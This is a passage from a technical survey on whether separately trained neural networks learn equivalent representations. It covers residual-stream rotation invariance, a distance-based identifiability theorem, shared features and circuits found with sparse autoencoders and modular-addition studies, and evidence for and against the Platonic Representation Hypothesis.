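Transformers have more freedom in the residual stream, where researchers most often look. The residual stream is a running vector for each token, to which every block of the network adds its output. A block reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, with the nonlinearity in between. We can therefore rotate the stream by the same rotation R at every layer, by multiplying every writing matrix by R, and undo R in every reading matrix. The nonlinearities receive the same numbers as before, so the network's output is unchanged.

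Most of the matrices would allow any invertible R, but normalization limits R to rotations and reflections, as it does in the last layer. *ARO* (2026) derives this exact invariance for a whole transformer with RMSNorm, a common normalization that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which would single out particular coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the next weight matrix can absorb these factors. If the factors differ and must stay in RMSNorm, the only rotations and reflections allowed are permutations of the coordinates with possible sign changes, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so the network has to be rewritten in an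 equivalent form before it can be rotated.

The residual networks of Deng and colleagues do not have this freedom to rotate the residual stream, because their blocks apply a ReLU immediately before adding to it. Transformers have a matrix between the nonlinearity and the stream, and that matrix can absorb the rotation.

Two transformers with identical predictions can therefore have residual streams that differ by an arbitrary rotation, so a direction taken from one may be meaningless in the other until someone finds the rotation. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, but the invariance does not prove that every pair with equal predictions is related by a rotation.

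### A guarantee based on distances

Nelson and colleagues proved a theorem about hidden layers that does not require the networks to agree on inputs outside the data. They split a network at a hidden layer into an encoder f, which computes the hidden representation, and a decoder g, which computes the output from it. If every optimal training run gives the same output g(f(x)), then the hidden representations of any two optimal runs differ by a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error of at most

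ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here L measures how much the decoder distorts distances. The decoder can stretch or shrink a short step in the hidden layer by a factor of at most 1 + L. With L = 0 the decoder preserves all short distances, and the error is zero. Δ is the largest distance between any two hidden representations. The constant c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The proof connects the two hidden layers through their shared output. Since g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), running the second decoder backwards gives

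f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))).

This map applies one decoder and then reverses the other, so it stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². An older geometric theorem implies that a map that almost preserves distances is close to a rigid motion, which preserves them exactly. The argument also requires the decoder to be smooth and to send different representations to different outputs. The representations must fill a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

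The bound is informative only when L is very small. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than the diameter only if L is below about 0.0014. If a decoder had ten layers and each could stretch distances by 1%, the total stretch could be 10.5%, and the bound would allow an error almost nine times the diameter. The constant c also grows with dimension, from about 2.5 in one dimension to 18.8 in three, and a language model's hidden layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

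The argument also has a gap for classifiers and language models. The theorem requires exactly identifiable outputs, but Nelson and colleagues apply it to last-layer embeddings, which are identifiable only up to a linear map. That map can distort distances even if the decoder does not. If the decoder leaves its input unchanged, the theorem would imply that the embeddings agree up to a rigid motion, but the earlier example with angles of 90 and 45 degrees shows that they need not. Using the centred logits as the output would close the gap, but the unembedding matrix would then be part of the decoder and would also have to nearly preserve distances.

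### The MNIST test and the pretrained pairs

Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem by training pairs of autoencoders on MNIST in a setup where they could control the distortion. An autoencoder compresses an input, here to two numbers, and then reconstructs it. All the weight matrices preserved lengths as far as their shapes allowed, so the distortion came mainly from the nonlinearity, which multiplied negative numbers by a factor α. The network is linear when α = 1, and the nonlinearity is an ordinary ReLU when α = 0.

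They tried six values of α with ten seeds each and discarded 11 of the 60 runs for poor reconstruction. As α approached 1, distortion fell and the two hidden layers became easier to align by a rigid motion, even though the reconstructions got worse. These results support the predicted trend but do not show that the bound is useful. Even at α = 0.9, the theoretical limit on stretching is 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, which permits an error of more than two diameters.

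They also compared pairs of pretrained models: two training runs of the language model Pythia-160M, two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images. One of the autoencoder pairs had models of different sizes. The table gives the average distance between matching representations after the best alignment of each kind, divided by the diameter.

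| Pair | Permutation | Rigid motion and scaling | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models "excellent" and the rigid alignment of the autoencoders similarly close. The reported errors are weaker evidence of close alignment than this description suggests. Pythia's linear error is about three times the autoencoders' and closer to ResNet's. A linear map removes only 40% of the error that remains after matching Pythia's coordinates one to one, compared with about 80% for the autoencoders.

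The pattern is also the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is a linear relationship for language models and a nearly rigid one for autoencoders. Allowing a general linear map instead of a rigid motion barely reduced the error for the Pythia language models, but it cut the autoencoders' error by more than half.

The errors are hard to judge in absolute terms because the comparison includes no unrelated networks. Measuring them against the diameter can also make them look small, since a few unusual inputs can make the diameter much larger than the typical distance. Nelson and colleagues also fitted and scored each map on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has the most freedom to overfit.

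The main limitation of the evidence on hidden layers is that the Pythia and ResNet representations come from the layer that feeds the softmax, which the basic theorem already covers. Only the two autoencoder pairs test a layer followed by nonlinear computation, so these measurements provide no evidence about the hidden layers of language models.

Nelson and colleagues also proved that independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining freedom. ICA looks for directions along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. If it converges well in both networks, their new coordinates should match except for order, sign and a small error. In the pretrained pairs, ICA gave 25% to 59% of the improvement that a rigid motion gave over a permutation, with Pythia lowest. Unlike the rigid motion, ICA works on each network separately and needs no matched inputs.

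A third theorem extends the result to structural identifiability when the process that generated the data also nearly preserves distances and its hidden factors are independent and not Gaussian. On four image datasets with known factors, ICA raised an autoencoder's average disentanglement score from 0.39 to 0.65.

### Do large language models meet the distortion condition?

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the condition is hard to test. They argue that common methods, including weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards dynamical isometry, where each layer neither stretches nor shrinks small changes much. This makes moderate distortion plausible. But by their conversion formula, an L of 0.0014 requires every stretching factor of the decoder to be within about 0.07% of 1, and nobody has shown that a large language model comes close to this.

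Normalization and attention in language models also conflict with the theorem's other assumptions. The final normalization discards a vector's length, so vectors that differ only in length give the same output. If the hidden representations fill a region with as many dimensions as the stream, the decoder must therefore send some different representations to the same output, which the theorem does not allow. Attention makes the prediction at one token also depend on the hidden vectors of earlier tokens, so the decoder is not a function of a single token's vector, which is what a probe usually reads.

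Training can also reward a network for distorting the distances between inputs. A classifier does well by giving all pictures of cats nearly the same output, however different they look, and a language model does well by giving the same prediction after many different texts. Both have to shrink distances that may have been large in earlier layers.

From the theorem, we would expect the guarantee to be weakest in the earliest layers, which have the most computation after them. The GPT-2 comparison by Roeder and colleagues fits this, since the last layers were the most similar. But when Kornblith and colleagues widened their image networks, the early layers were the first to become nearly identical under CKA. Early layers are close to the input, which both networks share, and the theory does not account for this because its argument works backwards from the output.

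## Do separately trained networks share features and circuits?

Researchers who reverse-engineer a network usually describe it as a set of features and the circuits that connect them. A linear map between two networks' layers does not by itself show that the same features and circuits describe both.

Barez and colleagues count something as a feature, usually a direction in activation space, if its activation predicts whether a concept is present and changing it changes the behaviour associated with that concept. They define a circuit as a graph whose nodes can be features or whole components, such as attention heads, and whose edges show how information passes between them.

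Single neurons are often poor candidates for features because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share neurons.

### What a linear map does to a list of features

Suppose we can write every activation vector in a layer as a weighted sum of feature directions, h = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …. If the second model's layer is Ah, then

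Ah = α₁(Aφ₁) + α₂(Aφ₂) + ….

Under linear equivalence, each feature φ in the first model has a counterpart Aφ in the second that is active on the same inputs and to the same degree. So once we have a list of features for one model, we can translate it to the other. But this works for any set of directions that spans the space, so linear equivalence gives no reason to prefer one list over another.

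Singling out the feature directions requires a further assumption, usually sparsity, which means that only a few features are active on any input. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and each input activates exactly one of two features, so that all activations lie on two lines, say the horizontal and vertical axes. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe every input with one nonzero number, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) span the same plane but need two. For example, (3, 0) is 1.5 times (1, 1) plus 1.5 times (1, −1). If an invertible linear map relates the activations of two models, it takes the two lines in one model to two lines in the other, so the models' sparse descriptions correspond. Assuming that the features are independent can also single out the directions, as in the ICA results of Nelson and colleagues.

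The usual tool for finding sparse features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of non-negative numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is its strength. Training lowers the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most of z at zero, either through a penalty on the size of its entries (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK).

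In practice, SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, which weakens the correspondence between equivalent models. A linear map can change distances, and therefore which errors add most to the reconstruction loss. Two SAEs could therefore learn different features even if the layers they were trained on were exactly linearly equivalent.

### Universal neurons

Neurons are still worth comparing because a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives each neuron's axis in activation space a special role. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. As a baseline, they repeated the search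 after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. They also tended to be inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that each represent a single concept.

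*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that these neurons appear early in training and that over 80% remain universal at later checkpoints. It also reports that disabling them significantly raises the loss, which suggests that they matter to the models' performance.

If two ReLU networks computed the same function, and that function determined their weights up to permutation and scaling, every neuron in one would have a perfectly correlated counterpart in the other. The theorems that would guarantee this do not cover GPT-2, but its retrained copies are far from this situation, since only 1% to 4% of their neurons match. The copies could still share features, because two models could represent the same feature using different mixtures of neurons.

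### Features matched across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for such features in models of different sizes or generations. They paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most on the same tokens, which required both models to split text into the same tokens. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and pairs in which one feature was matched to several others. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

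They next applied SVCCA to the decoder directions of the paired features. Unlike in the earlier comparisons, each row of the table is now a feature instead of an input. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. Groups of features with related meanings also matched. For 24 features related to emotions in two small Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs.

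These scores fit the equation above, in which a single matrix takes each feature direction to its counterpart. The distances between directions matched much less closely. A distance-based measure gave only 0.195 for the Gemma pair, though this was still far above chance. Features with similar activations did not always have similar directions. Some sets of feature pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

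The results cover only the feature pairs that passed the filters, so they show that some features have counterparts related by a linear map, but not what fraction of all features do. Features in the other 80% may be specific to one model, or an SAE may have missed their counterparts.

### The same activations, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often that happens. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features, which they matched one-to-one with the other SAE's features so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine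 similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

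Both SAEs were trained on identical activations from one network, so this experiment tests whether SAEs give a unique answer and leaves open whether different networks have the same features. But if two SAEs on one network share 42% of their features, finding 42% in common between two networks would be no evidence that the networks differ. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to the SAE loss, which has many local optima. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

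In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because they compared only decoder directions and used a different model and smaller SAEs.

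| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic explanations that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic explanations that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The unstable features also mattered less. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

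Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features occupy the same region in each SAE, but that each SAE divides the region differently. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The data identified the plane but not the directions within it, much as the data in Stan's example determined the sum λ₁ + λ₂ but neither term.

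The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is less direct. Its unstable features effectively span about 60% of the available dimensions, so two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The stronger evidence is that a linear classifier trained to identify the unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another.

About 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. Stability therefore reflects something that GPT-2 learned. Testing whether a retrained GPT-2 would have the same stable features would require training several SAEs on each of several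 networks.

### Clocks and pizzas

Evidence on circuits comes mostly from networks small enough to analyse completely. Researchers often use networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of this task regularly find that networks arrange both the input numbers and the unembeddings of the answers in a circle.

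Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks use such circles in two ways. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can read the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. For inputs a and b modulo p, the logits of a candidate answer c are

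Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency of the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the Clock logit of the correct answer is 1 for both 6 + 7 and 10 + 3. The Pizza logit is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. Networks compensate by combining circles with different frequencies.

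Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. In a transformer with fixed, uniform attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each of three circles, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. Transformers with attention between uniform and ordinary could learn either algorithm, or several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

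In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are different circuits. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole, including in models released by Zhong and colleagues. In both kinds of transformer, two principal components explained more than 99% of a group's variance, and the inputs formed the disc expected from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the true Clock does not arise in practice. Their evidence concerns the first layer after attention, so it is compatible with Zhong's finding that the two networks' logits differ. Architecture could still change the geometry, since a network that received the two inputs side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

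*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks use one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a handful of frequencies together identify it. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks, which had one to four layers, followed this pattern.

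McCracken and colleagues' unification leaves out details. They compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard procedure that programmers can implement in various ways, and their template allows random frequencies. Networks can therefore share the algorithm without sharing features.

### The same answers from uncorrelated representations

The choice of frequency matters for identifiability. On a circle of 59 numbers, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58 with frequency 1, but 7 and 52 with frequency 17. Both networks arrange the inputs on a circle, but in different orders, and no linear map takes one order to the other.

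The formulas above imply that circles with different frequencies are uncorrelated over all pairs of inputs. Two idealized networks with no frequency in common would therefore have a CCA of 0 in their last layers, even if both gave nearly all the probability to the right answer every time. If each network used three of the 29 possible frequencies, chosen at random, two networks would have none in common about 71% of the time. Modular addition thus gives a natural version of the construction in which KL divergence is tiny and representations are unrelated. This is consistent with the exact theorem because the two networks assign different logits to the wrong answers.

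Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that such choices do vary between seeds. They studied group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and the combining of permutations. They propose that networks turn each input into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and find the answer whose matrix matches the product. A group has several basic systems of matrices that would work, and in modular addition these correspond to the frequencies. Networks trained on permutations of five objects with 50 different seeds differed in which systems they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on one family of circuits, and against strong universality, in which they all learn the same circuits.

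### Two explanations of the same network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the permutation experiment and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Nearly all the neurons sorted permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that put object 5 first". The answer can be identified from enough of the cosets it belongs to, without any matrix multiplication.

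Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had pointed to matrices. They proved that neurons that sort by coset produce much the same statistical patterns as those taken as evidence for matrices, so the patterns cannot distinguish the two accounts. They used an intervention to test them instead. In the coset account, a neuron's input is zero when the answer belongs to a particular set and nonzero otherwise, but the ReLU discards the negative values. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should therefore lower the loss, which the matrix account does not predict. The replacement lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

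Both teams studied the same kind of network but gave conflicting explanations of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for a good explanation leave only one candidate. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from algorithms and looked for matches in the network. Several algorithms could pass the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

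Méloux and colleagues discuss one response, which is to require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. The absolute-value test shows how an additional criterion can rule out a candidate explanation. McCracken and colleagues take another approach, describing networks more abstractly so that rival explanations become versions of the same one. Either way, a difference between the circuits reported for two networks may come from the analysis, so it is weak evidence that the networks themselves differ.

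### How far up the grades the theorem reaches

The identifiability theorem assumes that two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, which Gurnee and colleagues call functional universality. Under the diversity condition, it implies that the networks' last layers are linearly equivalent and so contain the same information. It does not imply that the layers share distances or neighbours unless the architecture limits the linear map between them to a rotation.

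The theorem implies that if a direction in one model's last layer represents a concept, an equivalent model has a direction that is active on the same inputs. Deciding which directions count as features requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, and a tool that finds the same directions each time.

The theorem does not cover circuits, because it treats everything before the last layer as a single function f and does not restrict how a network computes f. The results on ReLU networks could extend to circuits, since networks with the same weights have the same circuits, but these results require the networks to share an architecture and produce equal outputs well beyond the training data. If two networks have equivalent last layers, someone who knows a feature in one layer can calculate its counterpart in the other, but would have to examine the second network to learn how it computes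 that feature.

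## Can the theory explain similarity across architectures, datasets and modalities?

Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows any architecture before the last layer, but it requires the two networks to have the same inputs, labels and output probabilities. Retrained copies of one model nearly meet this requirement, but models from different developers usually do not.

Models with different tokenizers predict different sets of labels. Suppose two tokenizers both contain the token "un", but only the first has a single token for "unhappy". The second model has to build that word from "un" and "happy", so it gives "un" a higher probability than the first model does, even if both assign the same probability to every word. The theorem's conclusion might still hold, because its proof needs equal log-ratios for only M + 1 suitable labels. Two models with different vocabularies would still have linearly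 equivalent last layers if they gave the same relative probabilities to enough suitable shared tokens.

Models trained on different data learn different probabilities. A model trained on British text gives "colour" a higher probability than a model trained on American text does, and more text from the same sources will not remove the difference. Models for different modalities also take different inputs, since a vision model receives pixels and a language model receives text. Many vision models do not predict labels, so they have no output distribution to compare with a language model's.

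Researchers report similarity in all these cases. To explain it, we need something other than equal predictions that the models have in common.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that sufficiently capable models recover the reality that produces both.

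Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they measured how much an image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption (the mKNN score). The score was higher for language models that were better at predicting text and for better vision models. However, it reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

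They also gave an idealized argument for convergence. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and each modality records every event without loss, so that each event has exactly one image and one sentence. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together or were drawn at random. Under mild conditions, its best solution satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] + c,

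where p(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. If two events each make up 10% of observations and together make up 5% of nearby pairs, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the logarithm is about 1.6. These probabilities are the same whether the events appear as images or as sentences, so both learners arrive at the same inner products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so the two sets of embeddings differ only by a rigid motion.

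This conclusion is stronger than that of Roeder's theorem, which gives only a linear map. It requires the same network to embed both members of a pair, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. A next-token predictor has a separate table of unembeddings, so the argument does not cover the language models in the experiment.

The assumption of lossless observation is also unrealistic. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no image conveys. They suggest that the information two modalities share limits how far their representations can align. Consistent with this, more detailed captions raised the alignment scores.

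### Recovering the same hidden factors

Structural identifiability offers another explanation. Suppose the same hidden factors z generate the data for two models, and each model recovers them up to an invertible linear map. Then f = Az and f′ = A′z, which gives

f′ = A′A⁻¹f.

The two models are linearly equivalent even if they share no labels. Besides the linear result for classifiers, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* proves that if the factors and the embeddings both have unit length, the map must be a rotation or reflection.

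Reizinger and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that the convergence described by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can arise in this way in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from tasks built from the data itself rather than from human labels. They also say that existing theory cannot explain why self-supervised learning works so well in practice.

Recovering hidden factors from a nonlinear process is impossible without some assumptions about the data, but these assumptions are hard to check. Nobody has a list of the true factors behind natural photographs, and large datasets with known factors are scarce. The usual test, classification accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, cannot show whether a network has recovered a factor that is irrelevant to the class, such as an object's orientation. The proofs for methods that compare altered copies of a picture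 also require the alterations to vary every factor, a requirement that Reizinger and colleagues call rather unrealistic.

Real networks can also fail to learn some of the factors, a problem known as dimensional collapse. The matrix A is then not invertible, and the argument above fails. A related problem arises across modalities. For example, a photograph depends on the camera angle, but its caption usually does not mention it. An image model and a text model would therefore recover different factors, even if each recovered everything its own data revealed.

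### A theorem about training pairs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) makes assumptions about the training pairs instead of the distribution of the hidden factors. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give related inputs similar embeddings, while a second term in the loss prevents it from giving every input the same embedding. The theorem assumes that each image or text determines the state of the world it describes, that the training pairs in both modalities link the same states, and that the best solution is unique up to a rotation. Each modality then only relabels the states, so the image and text networks solve the same problem and learn the same embedding up to a rotation.

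Uniqueness is the critical assumption. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) shows that it generally fails when both members of every pair come from exactly the same state. Such pairs never link different states, so training doesn't determine which states should be close together. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the embedding is a single number that must have mean 0 and variance 1. One network could embed the states as 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another as 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Each network gives both members of every pair the same embedding, but the two networks' embeddings are uncorrelated.

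The theorem still holds, because its pairs can also link different but related states, and the solution can then be unique. But the explanation then depends on image pairs and text pairs linking the same states equally often. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption does not determine everything in an image, so their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

Their experiments do show that the training objective matters. They trained text models on descriptions of web images and measured agreement with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. A JEPA trained on pairs of descriptions of the same image reached an mKNN score of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while a next-token predictor needed 900 million samples from the same corpus to reach 0.111. A larger JEPA with 109 million parameters reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language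 model more than 600 times its size. The JEPAs were not trained on images, but they had some visual information that ordinary text does not provide, because an image-captioning model had written many of the descriptions and the pairs showed which descriptions belonged to the same image.

The arguments so far make different assumptions and predict different amounts of agreement.

| Argument | What the two models must have in common | Predicted relation |
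|---|---|---|
| Roeder's theorem | Inputs, labels and output distribution | Invertible linear map |
| Co-occurrence argument of Huh and colleagues | Events that both modalities record without loss | Rigid motion |
| Recovery of hidden factors | The factors, generated as the theory assumes | Linear map, or a rotation or reflection if lengths are fixed |
| Theorem of Balestriero and LeCun | World states, the pairs that link them and a unique solution | Rotation or reflection |

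### Translation without matched texts

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much geometry models share by translating between them. They used text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, usually for search. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's vectors into another's. It trains on a million vectors from each model, with no passage embedded by both.

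The method trains networks to map both sets of vectors into and out of a common space. Translated vectors must be hard to distinguish from real ones, translating a vector there and back must return the original, and translation must preserve the inner products between vectors. To test it, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors was the right one. The table gives the range over pairs of models built on different pretrained networks.

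| Translation | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Between text models, on questions and Wikipedia passages like those in training | 82–100% |
| Between text models, on medical records | 1–60% |
| From CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to text models | 0–72% |
| From text models to CLIP | 0–35% |

The table leaves out pairs in which both models were built on BERT. For those pairs, matching the vectors without translation was already correct at least 99% of the time on the Wikipedia data, probably because the models inherited coordinates from similar pretrained weights.

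The first row is good evidence of shared geometry. Without matched texts, the method can use only the shape of each cloud of vectors, which an arbitrary linear map could distort. The requirement to preserve inner products would also hinder the method if the correct translation stretched some directions a lot. The embedding models therefore seem to agree on distances, which Roeder's theorem does not generally guarantee. But developers usually train such models contrastively, with one network embedding both texts in a pair, and identifiability theory already predicts that the representations of two such models are related by a rotation if their output distributions are equal. Different training data make exact equality unlikely, though the distributions may still be close.

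The poor results on medical records are harder to interpret. The models may arrange these texts differently from each other, or the translator may have learned a map that works only on texts similar to its training data. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and modality, and the weaker results for CLIP are consistent with this limit.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

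The original comparison of vision and language models used only 1,024 images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that in such a small collection, two items may be neighbours only because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with the caption of a photograph showing the same model of car from a different angle.

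They kept the original 1,024 images as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. The table gives mKNN scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Size of the collection | Nearest neighbour only | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Part of this fall occurs because mKNN depends on the number of inputs, as described earlier. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections with few neighbours. The stricter test therefore does not explain the whole fall, and the two modalities seem to organize fine details differently.

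This changes how we should read the calibration study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that agreement on neighbours survived correction for chance. The study used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, so the surviving agreement may have been about broad categories.

The trend with capability also weakened. In a collection of one million images, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, although the trend returned when the researchers compared 1% of the collection. Even with the original 1,024 images, newer language models did not continue the trend when the researchers measured capability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, though they partly continued it on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

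Short captions leave out much of an image, so Koepke and colleagues also tried detailed captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision models, reaching 51–58% of that level when they compared the order of all distances between images. They conclude that the modalities share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. Another of their results fits this conclusion less well, because agreement reached 77–85% of the level between vision models among images of the same class, where only fine distinctions are left.

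Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each object has a small set of attributes, which are the same for every model. A model represents the object as a weighted sum of the directions of its attributes, plus noise. Two objects with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any model with little noise. But the weights depend on the model, so larger distances can differ between models.

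This is almost the opposite of what linear identifiability predicts. Linear identifiability guarantees a linear map between two models, but not that they agree on neighbours. If the weights differ from object to object in ways specific to each model, two models may agree on neighbours without any single linear map between them. In support of their account, Bangachev and colleagues found that the sparse features of different models, extracted with SAEs, were often more similar than the original representations. Language models and text embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if more data reduces the noise.

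### Directions that change the output

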